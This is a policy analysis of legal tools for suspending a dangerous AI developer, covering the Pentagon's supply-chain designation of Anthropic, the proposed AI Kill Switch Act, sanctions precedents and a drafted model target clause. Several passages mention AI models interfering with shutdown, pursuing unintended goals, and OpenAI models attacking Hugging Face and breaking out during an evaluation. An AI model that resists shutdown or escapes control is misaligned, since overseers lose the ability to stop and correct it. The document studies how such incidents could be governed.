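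FASCSA has a broader definition. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that it covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that its motives didn't matter. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in the California case.

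The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, it reasoned that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and let it respond, and had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI policy. The courts therefore disagree about more than the two definitions. A drafter who expects a challenge in California should not assume that a hearing after the order will be enough.

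### The case for each side

The Pentagon's strongest argument is that soldiers need to know whether a system will work. Katsas accepted the department's concern that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". Users at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had already seen Claude refuse some requests in 2025. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

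Anthropic replies that the Pentagon could have bought another company's model, and even Lin agreed that it was free to do so. The health agency had been using the commercial version of Claude instead of the government one, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The Pentagon also tests each new model before installing it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version after installation. The D.C. Circuit thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates.

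The Pentagon answered that ending its own contract would not keep Claude out of products supplied by other contractors. That is a fair concern, but Lin pointed out that the memo justifying the designation did not mention it and that ordinary procurement rules already limit subcontracts with excluded companies.

Katsas's reading of "manipulate" is reasonable, but it covers many companies, because every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Judge Karen Henderson objected in her dissent that a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. She thought Congress had meant to protect government systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries.

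Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The FASCSA designation remains in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported in October that Lin had issued a permanent injunction and that nothing further had happened in her case.

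Even if the government wins every remaining appeal, FASCSA will not give it a suspension power. The statute concerns what the government and its contractors buy. Anthropic can still train models, run them and sell them to everyone else, including federal agencies outside the Pentagon. A procurement ban could financially pressure a developer that depended on military contracts, but it would do little to limit the use of a dangerous model with millions of private customers.

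### The AI Kill Switch Act

To stop such a model directly, the government would need a statute that applies to domestic developers whether or not they export anything. Rozenshtein argued in June that Congress would have to pass one, with meaningful standards and a defined process. On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Lieu's office complained in its announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), that Commerce had been forced to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic.

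The bill identifies developers by what they do and earn. A "covered entity" must:

- operate a covered technology, or a system that incorporates one;
- make it available to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar; and
- earn at least $500 million in gross revenue from it, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year.

The bill puts neither "and" nor "or" between these requirements, so the "and" in this list is an addition. But the bill defines a covered entity as one that "satisfies the following requirements", so a company has to meet all three. The training-cost test comes from the definition of "covered technology", an AI system whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company that spent $2 billion training a model but has not yet sold access to it is outside the definition because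 it does not meet the revenue test.

An affiliate is an entity that "controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with" another. The bill sets no ownership percentage and doesn't define control. It would treat the companies around a developer as follows:

| Company | Position under the bill |
|---|---|
| Affiliate | Its revenue counts toward the $500 million, but it is covered only if it also operates the technology and offers it to others |
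| Successor | Not mentioned; it must meet the tests itself |
| Cloud host or reseller of a model | Covered if it meets all three tests, which a small reseller would not |
| Company that only rents out chips | Probably not covered, because its customer operates the model |

Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security would issue orders through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The orders could require a company to stop running a model, cut off its users or shut it down. The company would also have to preserve the weights, but the bill doesn't expressly forbid selling a copy.

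The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. These incidents include interference with a shutdown, unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage, and a model pursuing goals that its developer or operator did not intend. Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the June dispute over Fable 5 and to the attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face. But a researcher who bypasses a model's safeguards has not clearly caused any of these incidents, so the Secretary might have had no power to act against Fable 5.

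The Hugging Face attack comes closer to meeting the definition, but the definition excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, the attack happened during an internal OpenAI evaluation. The government could argue that the test stopped being structured once the models broke out. The bill should make this explicit, because a developer is likely to discover dangerous behaviour during testing.

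A company that disobeyed an order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. For other violations, such as failing to maintain the ability to shut a model down, the maximum would be $2 million a day. A company at the revenue threshold of $500 million a year earns about $1.4 million a day from its models, so a $20 million daily penalty would be ruinous. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year earns about $137 million a day and might prefer to pay the penalty. The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction.

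The House referred the bill to committee, and it doesn't appear to have advanced since.

### Naming a company or setting a threshold

With a threshold, officials don't need to know a developer's name. If Alder renames itself or moves its business to a new subsidiary, the company running the model is still covered as long as it meets the tests. An order naming Alder would still bind it under a new name, but suppliers might not recognise the company.

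A threshold also makes it harder for a company to claim that officials singled it out for its opinions. If Congress named Alder in a statute, Alder could argue that the statute was an unconstitutional bill of attainder, a law that punishes a particular person without a trial.

The main weakness is that a developer can arrange its affairs to stay below the line. Suppose Alder earns $600 million from one model and divides the sales equally among three subsidiaries. Each earns $200 million, so none reaches $500 million alone. The Kill Switch Act adds their revenue together, and any of the three that operates the model and offers it to others is covered. The following table compares the approaches:

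| What Alder does | Order naming only Alder | Threshold for each company | Threshold that counts affiliates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes its name | Covered, though harder to recognise | Covered | Covered |
| Divides $600 million equally among three subsidiaries | Subsidiaries not covered | Subsidiaries not covered | Subsidiaries covered if they run and offer the model |
| Sells the model to Birch, an unrelated start-up | Birch not covered | Birch not covered at first | Birch not covered at first |
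| Trains a dangerous model for $60 million | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Birch is not covered because it earned nothing from the model in the previous calendar year. If it bought the model in January 2027 and earned $1 billion from it that year, it would not meet the revenue test until January 2028. Congress could close this gap by counting all earnings from the model in the previous year, including Alder's.

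The training-cost test could also weaken over time. If the price of cloud computing fell by a fifth, a training run that cost $110 million would cost $88 million. The bill doesn't specify whether to use the price when the developer trained the model or the price when the government issues an order. It lets the Secretary update the definitions every year, but a test based on the amount of computing used would be more stable than one based on its price.

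A threshold is better suited to permanent duties that a government can reasonably impose on every large developer, such as maintaining an off switch. Most of those developers will have done nothing to justify a suspension, so an order to stop should still name its target. A cheap model can be dangerous too, so the government should also be able to name a developer below the threshold if it has evidence that a particular model is dangerous.

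## Licences, mistakes and removal from the list

Suppose officials name Alder in an order that also covers every company Alder owns or controls. The order stops the training run, but it also restricts a subsidiary that sells scheduling software to hospitals. A clerk may also apply it by mistake to Alder Systems, an unrelated company with a similar name. Leaving the subsidiary out would not be safe, because Alder could move the run there. OFAC and BIS have the same problem, so they keep their restrictions broad, license the activities that should continue, and have procedures for releasing people they should not have restricted.

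### Licences and wind-down periods

A general licence can keep the harmless part of a designated company's business open. When OFAC sanctioned the Russian oil company Lukoil, the freeze also covered the petrol stations of its subsidiary Lukoil International. OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that on December 4, 2025, the agency licensed the maintenance, operation and wind-down of the stations to limit the effect on retail customers.

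OFAC also let Lukoil look for a buyer for its subsidiary Lukoil International. According to Mondaq's *Russia/Ukraine Sanctions Update* (2026), General License 131J of September 18, 2026, allowed companies to negotiate for the subsidiary and sign contingent contracts, which presumably take effect only if OFAC approves the sale. Business partners could also continue or wind down their dealings with the subsidiary until October 22, but could not send money to Russia. A similar licence would let Alder seek a buyer for its hospital subsidiary, and officials could check the buyer before the sale went through.

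The October deadline gave those partners 34 days. OFAC had issued the previous version of the licence only in August, so the partners could not plan much more than a month ahead. Short renewals keep pressure on the seller, but they are hard on a hospital that needs time to change its software.

Anyone with an interest in a transaction that no general licence covers can apply for a specific licence. The *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (eCFR, 1997) require the applicant to name everyone concerned in the transaction and allow OFAC to demand reports as a condition. In January 2023 OFAC gave Trinidad and Tobago a two-year licence to develop a gas field with Venezuela's sanctioned state oil company, but it withdrew its permission in April 2025. The regulations set no deadline for deciding an application and let OFAC revoke any licence at any time, so a specific licence is a poor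 way to authorise an urgent repair.

BIS sets a licence review policy for each company on the Entity List. These policies range from a presumption of denial, as in Zhipu's entry of January 2025, to case-by-case review. A suspension order could instead set the policy by activity, with a presumption of denial for new chips and case-by-case review for spare parts.

BIS has also used a general licence for a listed company. On May 20, 2019, four days after listing Huawei, it let suppliers keep supporting existing networks and phones, and tell Huawei about security flaws, for 90 days. BIS renewed the licence several times and let it lapse in August 2020. The licence is probably the best precedent for allowing security repairs to a suspended developer's products.

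An order against Alder could divide its permissions like this:

| Activity | Suitable permission | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing security flaws in products that customers still use | General, from the first day | Alder may not use the repairs to develop a new model |
| The hospital subsidiary's ordinary business | General, while the order lasts | The subsidiary may not supply Alder with chips or computing time |
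| Customers retrieving their own data | General, for 30 days | The cloud operator may not release Alder's weights |
| Safety tests on the suspended model | Specific | Named staff do the work on machines that officials can inspect |
| The training run | None | |

The first row needs a careful definition because a repair can involve training. Anthropic fixed Fable 5 in June by training a new filter, which a total ban on "training" would have forbidden. The order could allow training for repairs up to a small, fixed amount of computing and require Alder to report each repair.

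### Suppliers who refuse lawful business

A licence permits a supplier to deal with a company but does not require it to. A cloud operator that earns only $2,000 a month from Alder's hospital subsidiary may close the account rather than risk a penalty for misreading the licence.

Anthropic did something similar when it cut off American customers whom Lutnick's first letter allowed it to serve. Banks have long treated charities this way. *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (2017), a Charity & Security Network survey of American nonprofits that work abroad, found that about two-thirds had trouble with financial services, such as delayed transfers. The network campaigns on this issue, and the survey does not isolate the effect of sanctions, because banks were also worried about money-laundering rules. It also doesn't show that every delayed payment was lawful, but most of these charities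 were probably not on any sanctions list.

Two OFAC rules probably make cautious suppliers more nervous. The agency's policy is not to grant a specific licence for a transaction that a general licence already covers, so a supplier that wants written permission for its own transaction usually can't get it that way. And a supplier that misses the deadline for a report required by a general licence may lose the licence's protection and so have broken the law.

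A suspension order could avoid both problems. It could guarantee suppliers an answer to their questions within two working days and protect any supplier that relied on the answer. It could also set a small fine for a late report and leave the permission in place.

The permission should be worded so that a clerk can apply it, as in "You may continue to supply the companies in Annex B with any service except computing power for AI training." A sentence such as "This order does not affect lawful business" is of little use to her, because she is trying to find out what is lawful. The order should also protect an operator from a customer's lawsuit if the operator pauses service while waiting for officials to answer a question. That protection should end once officials clear the customer, because otherwise the operator would have no reason to restore the service.

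### Property frozen by mistake

A licence doesn't help Alder Systems much, because it should never have been restricted. Under section 501.806 of OFAC's regulations, a company that froze property because of mistaken identity or a typing error can ask OFAC to release it. The request should explain the mistake and, where relevant, include identification for the person whose property was frozen. If OFAC agrees, it directs the company to release the property.

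The procedure is for whoever froze the property and reported it, so the victim has to persuade a bank or cloud operator to make the request. If it refuses, the victim can apply for a specific licence as a party with an interest in the transaction. Neither procedure has a deadline, so a start-up whose cloud operator wrongly froze its model weights could run out of money before it got an answer.

An AI order should let the customer apply directly, using its company registration number as proof, and give officials perhaps two working days to reply. The agency should also correct its own entries quickly, because until it does, an exporter may refuse an innocent company whose address was listed by mistake. In one rule, BIS replaced incorrect addresses for two parties on the Entity List.

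### Asking to come off a list

A person whom OFAC has deliberately listed can petition for removal under section 501.807. The petitioner can argue that OFAC had too little basis for the listing or that circumstances have changed, and can also propose a remedy, such as reorganising a company or having someone resign. OFAC may ask for more information and can refuse a meeting. It must give a written decision but has no deadline for doing so.

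OFAC opened an online portal for these petitions in June 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *US De-listing*. OFAC says the form takes about an hour. Listed people can also use it to request a "courtesy document", which gives the sources of unclassified information behind the decision. The document is useful to someone who believes OFAC relied on a false newspaper report, but it doesn't reveal classified evidence.

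A subsidiary that OFAC never listed, and that is blocked only through the 50 percent rule, may not need to petition. A commentary on *OFAC RPPR 31 CFR 501.807* points out that the subsidiary becomes unblocked automatically once enough of it is sold outside the United States, though property already frozen stays frozen.

Neither OFAC nor BIS appears to publish average waiting times, and individual cases vary widely. OFAC sanctioned Mikhail Zadornov, a former Russian finance minister who ran the bank Otkritie, in April 2022. He left the bank that December and sued in August 2024. RTVI's Russian-language report *Сына Потанина исключили из санкционного списка США* says news of his removal came in April 2026, four years after the listing. Zadornov had complained that OFAC removed former colleagues after they resigned and petitioned. RTVI also reports that OFAC gave no reasons for a later round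 of removals, which included a son of Vladimir Potanin. Without published reasons, others on the list can't easily tell what they would have to change.

A party on the Entity List has had an explicit right to request removal since August 2008. It writes to the chair of the End-User Review Committee with its reasons, and a senior BIS official sends it the decision. The committee reviews the whole list every year, according to BIS, and any member agency can propose a change between reviews.

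A majority can add a company to the list, but only a unanimous vote can remove it, so one department can keep it there after the others have changed their minds. This may be sensible for a company that smuggles weapons parts, since a mistaken removal could be dangerous, but it is a bad rule for an emergency AI order that officials issue before they have all the facts. Such an order should expire after a fixed period unless officials renew it, so that a divided committee cannot keep it in force by doing nothing.

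Lutnick did not need a committee vote to end the June 2026 order, and he lifted it after 18 days. The quick decision helped Anthropic, but it depended on one official's goodwill.

### Xiaomi's listing and a weak file

A company that can't persuade the agency may go to court, where the government can lose the whole listing if its evidence is weak. In January 2021 the Pentagon put Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, on an earlier version of its list of Chinese military companies. The listing would soon have barred Americans from buying Xiaomi's shares. The Pentagon based it mainly on Xiaomi's investment in 5G and artificial intelligence and on a Chinese government award to its founder, Lei Jun.

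In *Xiaomi Corp. v. Department of Defense* (2021), Judge Rudolph Contreras found that the Pentagon probably did not have enough evidence of a military tie, and he blocked the restrictions in March. The evidence included Xiaomi's investment in 5G and AI, which is common among consumer electronics companies. The statute covered companies "affiliated with" the Chinese military, which he read as requiring effective control or common ownership. The Pentagon agreed in May to drop the listing. By then Contreras had also blocked its listing of a second company, Luokung.

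A judge normally reviews an agency's decision on the record the agency had at the time, so any better evidence the Pentagon might have left out, or found by looking longer, would not normally count. Officials who suspend an AI developer should therefore put specific evidence in the file before they issue the order, such as test results or the operator's logs of the training run. A finding that the developer trains large models and has government customers is too general, because it describes most of the industry. Officials should also define "affiliate" in the order, since a judge may otherwise read it more narrowly than they intended.

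### The En+ settlement

Most companies would rather negotiate than wait for a court. The fullest public example is OFAC's settlement with three companies linked to the Russian industrialist Oleg Deripaska. On April 6, 2018, OFAC sanctioned Deripaska, his holding company En+, the aluminium producer Rusal, and the power company EuroSibEnergo. He owned about 70 percent of En+, which controlled the other two companies.

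The companies petitioned for removal and negotiated for eight months. OFAC licensed some of their business in the meantime, and in December it extended the licences so that the companies could change their boards and move shares away from blocked people, according to Willkie's *OFAC extends time for RUSAL* (2019). OFAC lifted the sanctions on January 27, 2019, the day before the licences were due to expire. The process took just under ten months. A source quoted in The Moscow Times' *Biting the Bullet Not the Dust* (2024) said this kind of negotiation could have lasted years.

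U.S. Treasury (2018) set out the terms in a letter to Congress. The main changes in numbers were:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deripaska's stake in En+ | About 70% | 44.95% |
| Independent directors of En+ | 3 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Independent directors of Rusal | 6 of 18 | 8 of 14 |

Deripaska's stake fell in three ways. VTB, a Russian state bank, took shares that he had pledged as security for debts. The commodities trader Glencore exchanged its Rusal shares for new En+ shares. Deripaska also gave shares to a charitable foundation. He received no cash, and any future dividends would go into a blocked account. But if VTB cancelled debts worth more than the shares it took, he gained from the deal. The German Marshall Fund's *Deripaska, EN+, and Rusal* says that whether he gained depends largely on the market value of those shares.

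Deripaska's 44.95 percent stake in En+ would have satisfied the 50 percent rule on its own. OFAC asked for more because it had sanctioned En+ for being "owned or controlled" by him, and someone with 45 percent of the votes can often control a company whose other shareholders are divided. He could therefore vote no more than 35 percent of the shares, and a trust would vote the remaining 9.95 percent with the majority of the other shareholders. Independent trustees would also vote the shares of several people with family or professional ties to him.

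Deripaska could nominate up to four En+ directors, but they could not sit on the audit or nominations committees. A search firm helped choose the other eight, and OFAC vetted the whole board. Deripaska could not nominate any directors at Rusal, and Rusal's chairman had to leave.

En+ and Rusal had to certify every month that they were following the terms. They also had to send OFAC their board minutes, quarterly reports and audits of any dealings with Deripaska, and tell it at once about changes to the independent directors or trustees. EuroSibEnergo's director had to certify monthly that he or she was not acting for Deripaska. These duties last as long as Deripaska stays on the SDN List, and OFAC can relist the companies if they break the terms.

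### Why Treasury agreed, and why Congress objected

Treasury said the companies had never been its main target. It had sanctioned them because of their ties to Deripaska, and it wanted to cut his ownership and end his control. It also had a practical reason to ease the sanctions, because Rusal was the world's second-largest aluminium producer and the price of aluminium had soared after the designation. Without OFAC's licences, Rusal's subsidiaries in Ireland, Jamaica and several other countries would have faced closure. *House votes overwhelmingly to maintain Russian sanctions* (Jalonick, 2019) reports that Treasury also warned that Russia might nationalise the company if the sanctions stayed.

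Many members of Congress doubted that the separation was real. In the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2019), Senator Chuck Schumer questioned whether Treasury could monitor the deal and complained that announcing it just before the holidays had used up much of the 30-day review. Senator Sherrod Brown feared that Deripaska would remain "in the driver's seat" (Senate Banking Committee's *Brown Statement On Resolution Of Disapproval Of Treasury's Decision*). A motion to advance a resolution against the deal got 57 votes in the Senate, three short of the 60 needed (Associated Press, 2019). The next day the House voted 362–53 to keep the sanctions, but by then its vote was symbolic.

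The critics' best evidence was the new distribution of votes. *Questions linger over Deripaska's Rusal influence after U.S. deal* (Devitt and Mohammed, 2019) reports that Glencore, Deripaska's long-term partner, had 10.55 percent of the votes and VTB, which the Kremlin controlled, had 7.35 percent. With Deripaska's 35 percent, that makes 52.9 percent. One of the trustees was a Jersey law firm that had worked for Deripaska for years, and OFAC would rely heavily on the companies to report any secret cooperation.

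Treasury replied that it had its own investigators and could sanction VTB or Glencore if they acted for Deripaska. That threat was serious for Glencore, a Swiss company that trades worldwide, but probably weaker for VTB, which was already under narrower US sanctions.

Two former sanctions officials told Devitt and Mohammed that the deal ended Deripaska's control but was not meant to end his influence. A commentary on the *Agreement Between En+ Group PLC, UC Rusal, and OFAC* makes the same distinction, and a source close to En+ said the company was "not pretending" that he had gone completely. Most of the managers he had recruited stayed. In 2026 he still owned 44.95 percent of En+, with his votes capped at 35 percent, according to TASS. The formal limits have therefore lasted, but the share register doesn't show how often the managers still ask for his advice.

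Treasury could accept some remaining influence because it had no objection to Rusal making aluminium. Similar terms might suit Alder's hospital subsidiary, which could keep trading under independent directors if it certified that it gave Alder no computing power. But replacing Alder's own directors would not make its model safe, since the new directors could continue the same training run. To get off the list, Alder would have to fix the model and let outsiders test it.

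Officials would need the cloud operator's usage records every day and a list of everyone who could copy the weights, instead of monthly certificates. The duty to provide this information should last as long as the dangerous model exists, even if the founder has sold his shares.

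## A model target clause, tested against evasion

Alder and the companies connected to it are fictional. An order against Alder would need a target clause that defines which people and companies the order covers. The clause below is an original illustration, not existing law, and an agency could probably use it against an American developer only if Congress passed a statute allowing that.

Ruth Calder founded Alder and owns 60 percent of the parent company. For its latest training run, the group gets computing power from five companies:

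| Company | Owners | Role | Nvidia H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder Holdings, Delaware | Calder 60%, investors 40% | Parent, which owns the weights | None |
| Alder Training, Texas | Alder Holdings 100% | Trains the model | 2,400 of its own |
| Hazel Compute, Texas | Alder Holdings 49%, a pension fund 51% | Joint venture that does part of the training | 1,200 of its own |
| Rowan Research, Ireland | Jonas Pell 100% | Research company that tests and retrains copies of the model | 600 rented in Ireland |
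| Sedge Cloud, Texas | Unrelated investors | Reseller to Alder Training | 500 |
| Tern Cloud, Singapore | Unrelated investors | Reseller to Alder Training | 500 |

Officials first questioned Alder about the model on March 1, and they issue the order on May 3. Alder Holdings owned 55 percent of Hazel until April 12, when it sold 6 percent to the pension fund. Alder still appoints three of Hazel's five directors. Pell was Calder's deputy for six years. Alder pays Rowan's bills.

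If the order named only Alder Holdings and Alder Training and required suppliers to cut them off, it would stop 3,400 of the 5,200 chips. Hazel and Rowan could continue the run on the other 1,800.

### The clause

> From May 3, a restricted person (anyone covered by limbs 1 to 4) must stop the suspended work, which means training, running or giving access to the model in Annex B or any model made from its weights. Persons covered by limbs 1 to 3 must also stop training new models.
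>
> 1. Named persons are everyone in Annex A, under any name they use.
>
> 2. Owned entities are those in which persons covered by limb 1 or this limb together own 50 percent or more. An entity that met this test at any time since March 1 stays restricted until the Agency releases it.
>
> 3. Controlled entities and agents are those who train or run a model under the direction or on behalf of a person covered by limb 1 or 2. Supplying computing power in the ordinary course of business does not count.
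>
> 4. Successors and recipients are those who, since March 1, have (a) received a copy of the weights of the model in Annex B, or the right to run or change them, or (b) taken over a restricted person's computing contract, or ten or more of its technical staff, and are continuing its training run. Limb 4(b) applies to a person only once the Agency has given them five working days to reply and added them to Annex A.
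>
> 5. No one may supply advanced computing power, directly or through others, to or for a person covered by limbs 1 to 3, or to anyone for the suspended work. A supplier may not transfer a restricted person's contract or release weights it holds for that person. A supplier is liable regardless of what it knew if its direct customer is in Annex A or now meets the 50 percent test. Otherwise it is liable only if it knew or had reason to know. A supplier must identify the owners and large customers of any customer that uses more than 180,000 H100-hours in 30 days, and report to the Agency any customer that uses more than 36,000. If a customer does not answer within two working days, the supplier has reason to know and may suspend service despite any contract.
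>
> 6. Annex C lists what suppliers may continue to provide. The Agency must answer a request for a licence or release within five working days. The order ends on August 1 unless the Agency renews it and publishes new reasons.

The opening sentence instructs Alder directly, because a ban on suppliers would not stop Alder from using the 2,400 chips it already owns. It also avoids the phrase "advanced AI", because official terms change. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses "Super Intelligence" throughout instead of "Artificial Intelligence", following an executive order. Annex B would describe the model by its technical features as well as its names, so that Alder could not evade the order by selling the same weights under another brand.

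### Where each limb comes from

| Limb | Adapted from | Who applies it | Information needed | Automatic or after notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Named persons | SDN List and Entity List entries | The target and every supplier | Names, company numbers, addresses | Automatic |
| 2. Owned entities | OFAC's 50 percent rule | The entity and its direct suppliers | Share registers for today and since March 1 | Automatic |
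| 3. Controlled entities and agents | OFAC's "acting for" ground and the EU's signs of control | The entity, suppliers that know the facts, and officials | Log-ins, payments, approval of changes to the run | Automatic for those who know; after notice for other suppliers |
| 4(a). Recipients of weights | No close precedent | The recipient and suppliers that know | Records of copying, and the contract | Automatic |
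| 4(b). Recipients of contracts or staff | BIS's related-person orders | Officials | Contracts, staff records, code and data | After notice |
| 5. Suppliers | OFAC's ban on indirect dealings and BIS's remote-access rule | Every supplier | Customers' owners, large customers and hours of use | Automatic |
| 6. Licences and review | OFAC's licences and BIS's temporary denial orders | Officials | Evidence about the model and the applicant | End date automatic; licences outside Annex C on request |

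Annex A needs enough detail for a clerk to recognise each person. BIS's *Standard Terms of Orders Denying Export Privileges* require every denial order to include the name and address of each denied or related person. BIS's *Order Denying Export Privileges* (2016) also gives a man's inmate number and the Oklahoma prison where he was held. Annex A would list Alder Holdings, Alder Training and Calder. Calder could keep her bank account, since the order isn't a freeze, but any new company in which she took a half share would be restricted from the day she formed it.

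The ownership limb contains its own test because the equivalent BIS rule is still suspended under BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The words "or this limb" reproduce OFAC's way of counting ownership through a chain of companies. But the limb is stricter than OFAC's rule about past owners, because it goes back to March 1. OFAC's rule wouldn't cover a company whose blocked owner had genuinely sold down to 49 percent before the designation.

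The control limb excludes ordinary suppliers to prevent an absurd result. Without the exclusion, Sedge might count as running a model on Alder's behalf merely because it rented out the machines. Sedge would then become a restricted person, and its own suppliers would have to stop supplying it.

Existing wording on successors was too weak to copy. The 2016 denial order covered the man's "successors, assigns, employees, agents or representatives", but only when they were acting on his behalf. A company that bought Alder's model for its own purposes would not be acting on Alder's behalf, so the clause restricts whoever receives the weights. The nearest official attempt to control weights was an export category in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has now removed, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

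For contracts and staff, the clause follows the BIS procedure in eCFR's *Related persons*, including the usual notice and chance to object. It covers fewer people because officials would have to show, perhaps from code, training data or saved copies of the model, that the recipient was continuing Alder's training run.

An H100-hour is one H100 running for an hour, and faster chips count in proportion to their processing performance. By the figures in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), an Nvidia B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s. A customer would reach 180,000 H100-hours by running 250 H100s or about 110 B200s continuously for 30 days, and 36,000 by running 50 H100s or about 22 B200s for the same period. BIS's remote-access rule starts at 758 H100s. The clause can start lower because its thresholds determine which customers a supplier must ask about or report, not which ones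 it must refuse. BIS guidance from May 2025 focused instead on data centres above 10 megawatts, but a building's power supply doesn't show how much computing one customer uses.

BIS already collects similar information about shipments. According to the Federal Register, in January 2026 it began requiring applicants for certain chip licences to list remote users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent is. Some suppliers must also file monthly reports. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says these identify the parties, their ultimate parents, the product, its processing performance, the quantity and the date. A cloud operator could use much the same form, replacing the product code with an account number and hours of use.

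The clause's end date is modeled on BIS's temporary denial orders, which BIS can issue without a hearing to prevent an imminent export violation. Under eCFR's *Temporary denials*, the first order lasts at most 180 days. BIS can renew it for up to another 180 days, or up to a year if there is a pattern of repeated or continuing apparent violations. BIS must request a renewal at least 20 days before the order expires, and the company can normally object until seven days before expiry. An appeal takes about three weeks: a judge has 10 working days to make a recommendation, and the final decision is due within five more. The order stays in force during the appeal.

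The clause limits an emergency order to 90 days because officials may issue one on thin evidence. BIS can renew a temporary denial order repeatedly, so a time limit alone would not force officials to look at the case again. The clause therefore requires new reasons for each renewal.

### Seven attempts to escape

| Move | Limb that applies | How fast | Whom it could restrict wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
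| New name | Named persons; for a new company, ownership or control | As soon as the supplier checks the company number; longer for a new company | Companies with similar names |
| Stake cut to 49 percent | Ownership, looking back to March 1 | Once the customer shows its past share registers | The pension fund that owns the rest of Hazel |
| Sale to an associate | Suppliers and recipients of weights, or control | The same day at Sedge; perhaps weeks if officials must prove control | A former colleague who is now independent |
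| Genuine sale to a stranger | Recipients of weights | On receipt of the weights | A buyer able to make the model safe |
| Licence of the weights with a transfer of staff | Recipients of weights; staff after notice | On receipt of the rights; at least five working days for staff alone | Engineers who are doing unrelated work |
| Renting through two resellers | Suppliers | Two working days if the customer answers truthfully or refuses; unknown if it lies | The resellers' other customers |
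| Splitting work below a threshold | Suppliers, if reports reveal the pattern | Days at best, and possibly never | Small customers who must disclose their details |

If Alder Training renames itself Cedar Labs, it keeps its company number and stays restricted. A supplier that searches only by name could miss it until officials add the new name to Annex A. Alder could instead form a new company called Cedar Labs with nominal owners, as OFAC describes a drug-trafficking company doing. Neither the old number nor the share register would reveal the connection. The operator might still notice that the new customer used Alder's payment card or the same engineers' log-ins, which would give it reason to know that the control limb applied.

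**A stake cut to 49 percent.** Alder's sale of Hazel shares on April 12 came too late, because Hazel met the ownership test on March 1. If Alder had sold the shares in February, Hazel would not have met that test, and officials would have had to rely on the control test, for example by showing that Alder's engineers still directed the training on Hazel's machines. Alder's power to appoint three directors would have supported the case but might not have proved it.

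An earlier date would stop more sales of this kind, but it would also restrict companies that Alder had sold for ordinary reasons and require suppliers to ask for older records. The date of the first official inquiry is a reasonable compromise, because Alder had an obvious reason to rearrange its shares after that. The pension fund may have bought its extra 6 percent innocently. To free Hazel, the fund could ask for a release and show that Alder's staff could no longer use the machines.

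**A sale to an associate.** Suppose Alder sells Pell a copy of the weights and its rental contracts with Sedge and Tern for $1 million. Rowan becomes restricted when it receives the weights, and Sedge may not transfer its contract. Nobody has to prove that the price was too low or that Pell is still loyal to Calder. If Alder sold him only chips, the case would depend on the control limb. Alder's payments to Rowan would help the case, and a supplier's history with the people involved might too. In one of its trust cases, OFAC found that a fiduciary should have known who was really making decisions, partly from past dealings with the blocked person.

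**A genuine sale to a stranger.** Suppose Alder auctions the weights, and Linden, an unrelated software company, pays a fair price. A genuine sale outside US jurisdiction can free a company from its former owner's sanctions, according to Akin's *OFAC Issues Sanctions Advisory on Sham Transactions, Identifies Red Flags*. But the clause still restricts Linden, because a change of owner doesn't make the model safe.

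Linden can keep its other models and continue to rent chips for them, but it needs a licence for the suspended work, including safety tests on the model it bought. The licence requirement could delay repairs if Linden has better safety engineers than Alder. If Linden bought Alder's hospital-software subsidiary instead, the subsidiary would remain restricted until officials released it, although Annex C would let suppliers continue its ordinary service. A careful buyer would make the sale conditional on the release.

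**Licensing the weights and transferring staff.** Alder could keep ownership of the weights and sell Birch a licence to use them, while 80 engineers move to Birch. The clause covers "the right to run or change" the weights because Birch might work on Alder's machines without receiving a copy. An ordinary customer who sends questions to the model doesn't have that right, so isn't a recipient under the clause.

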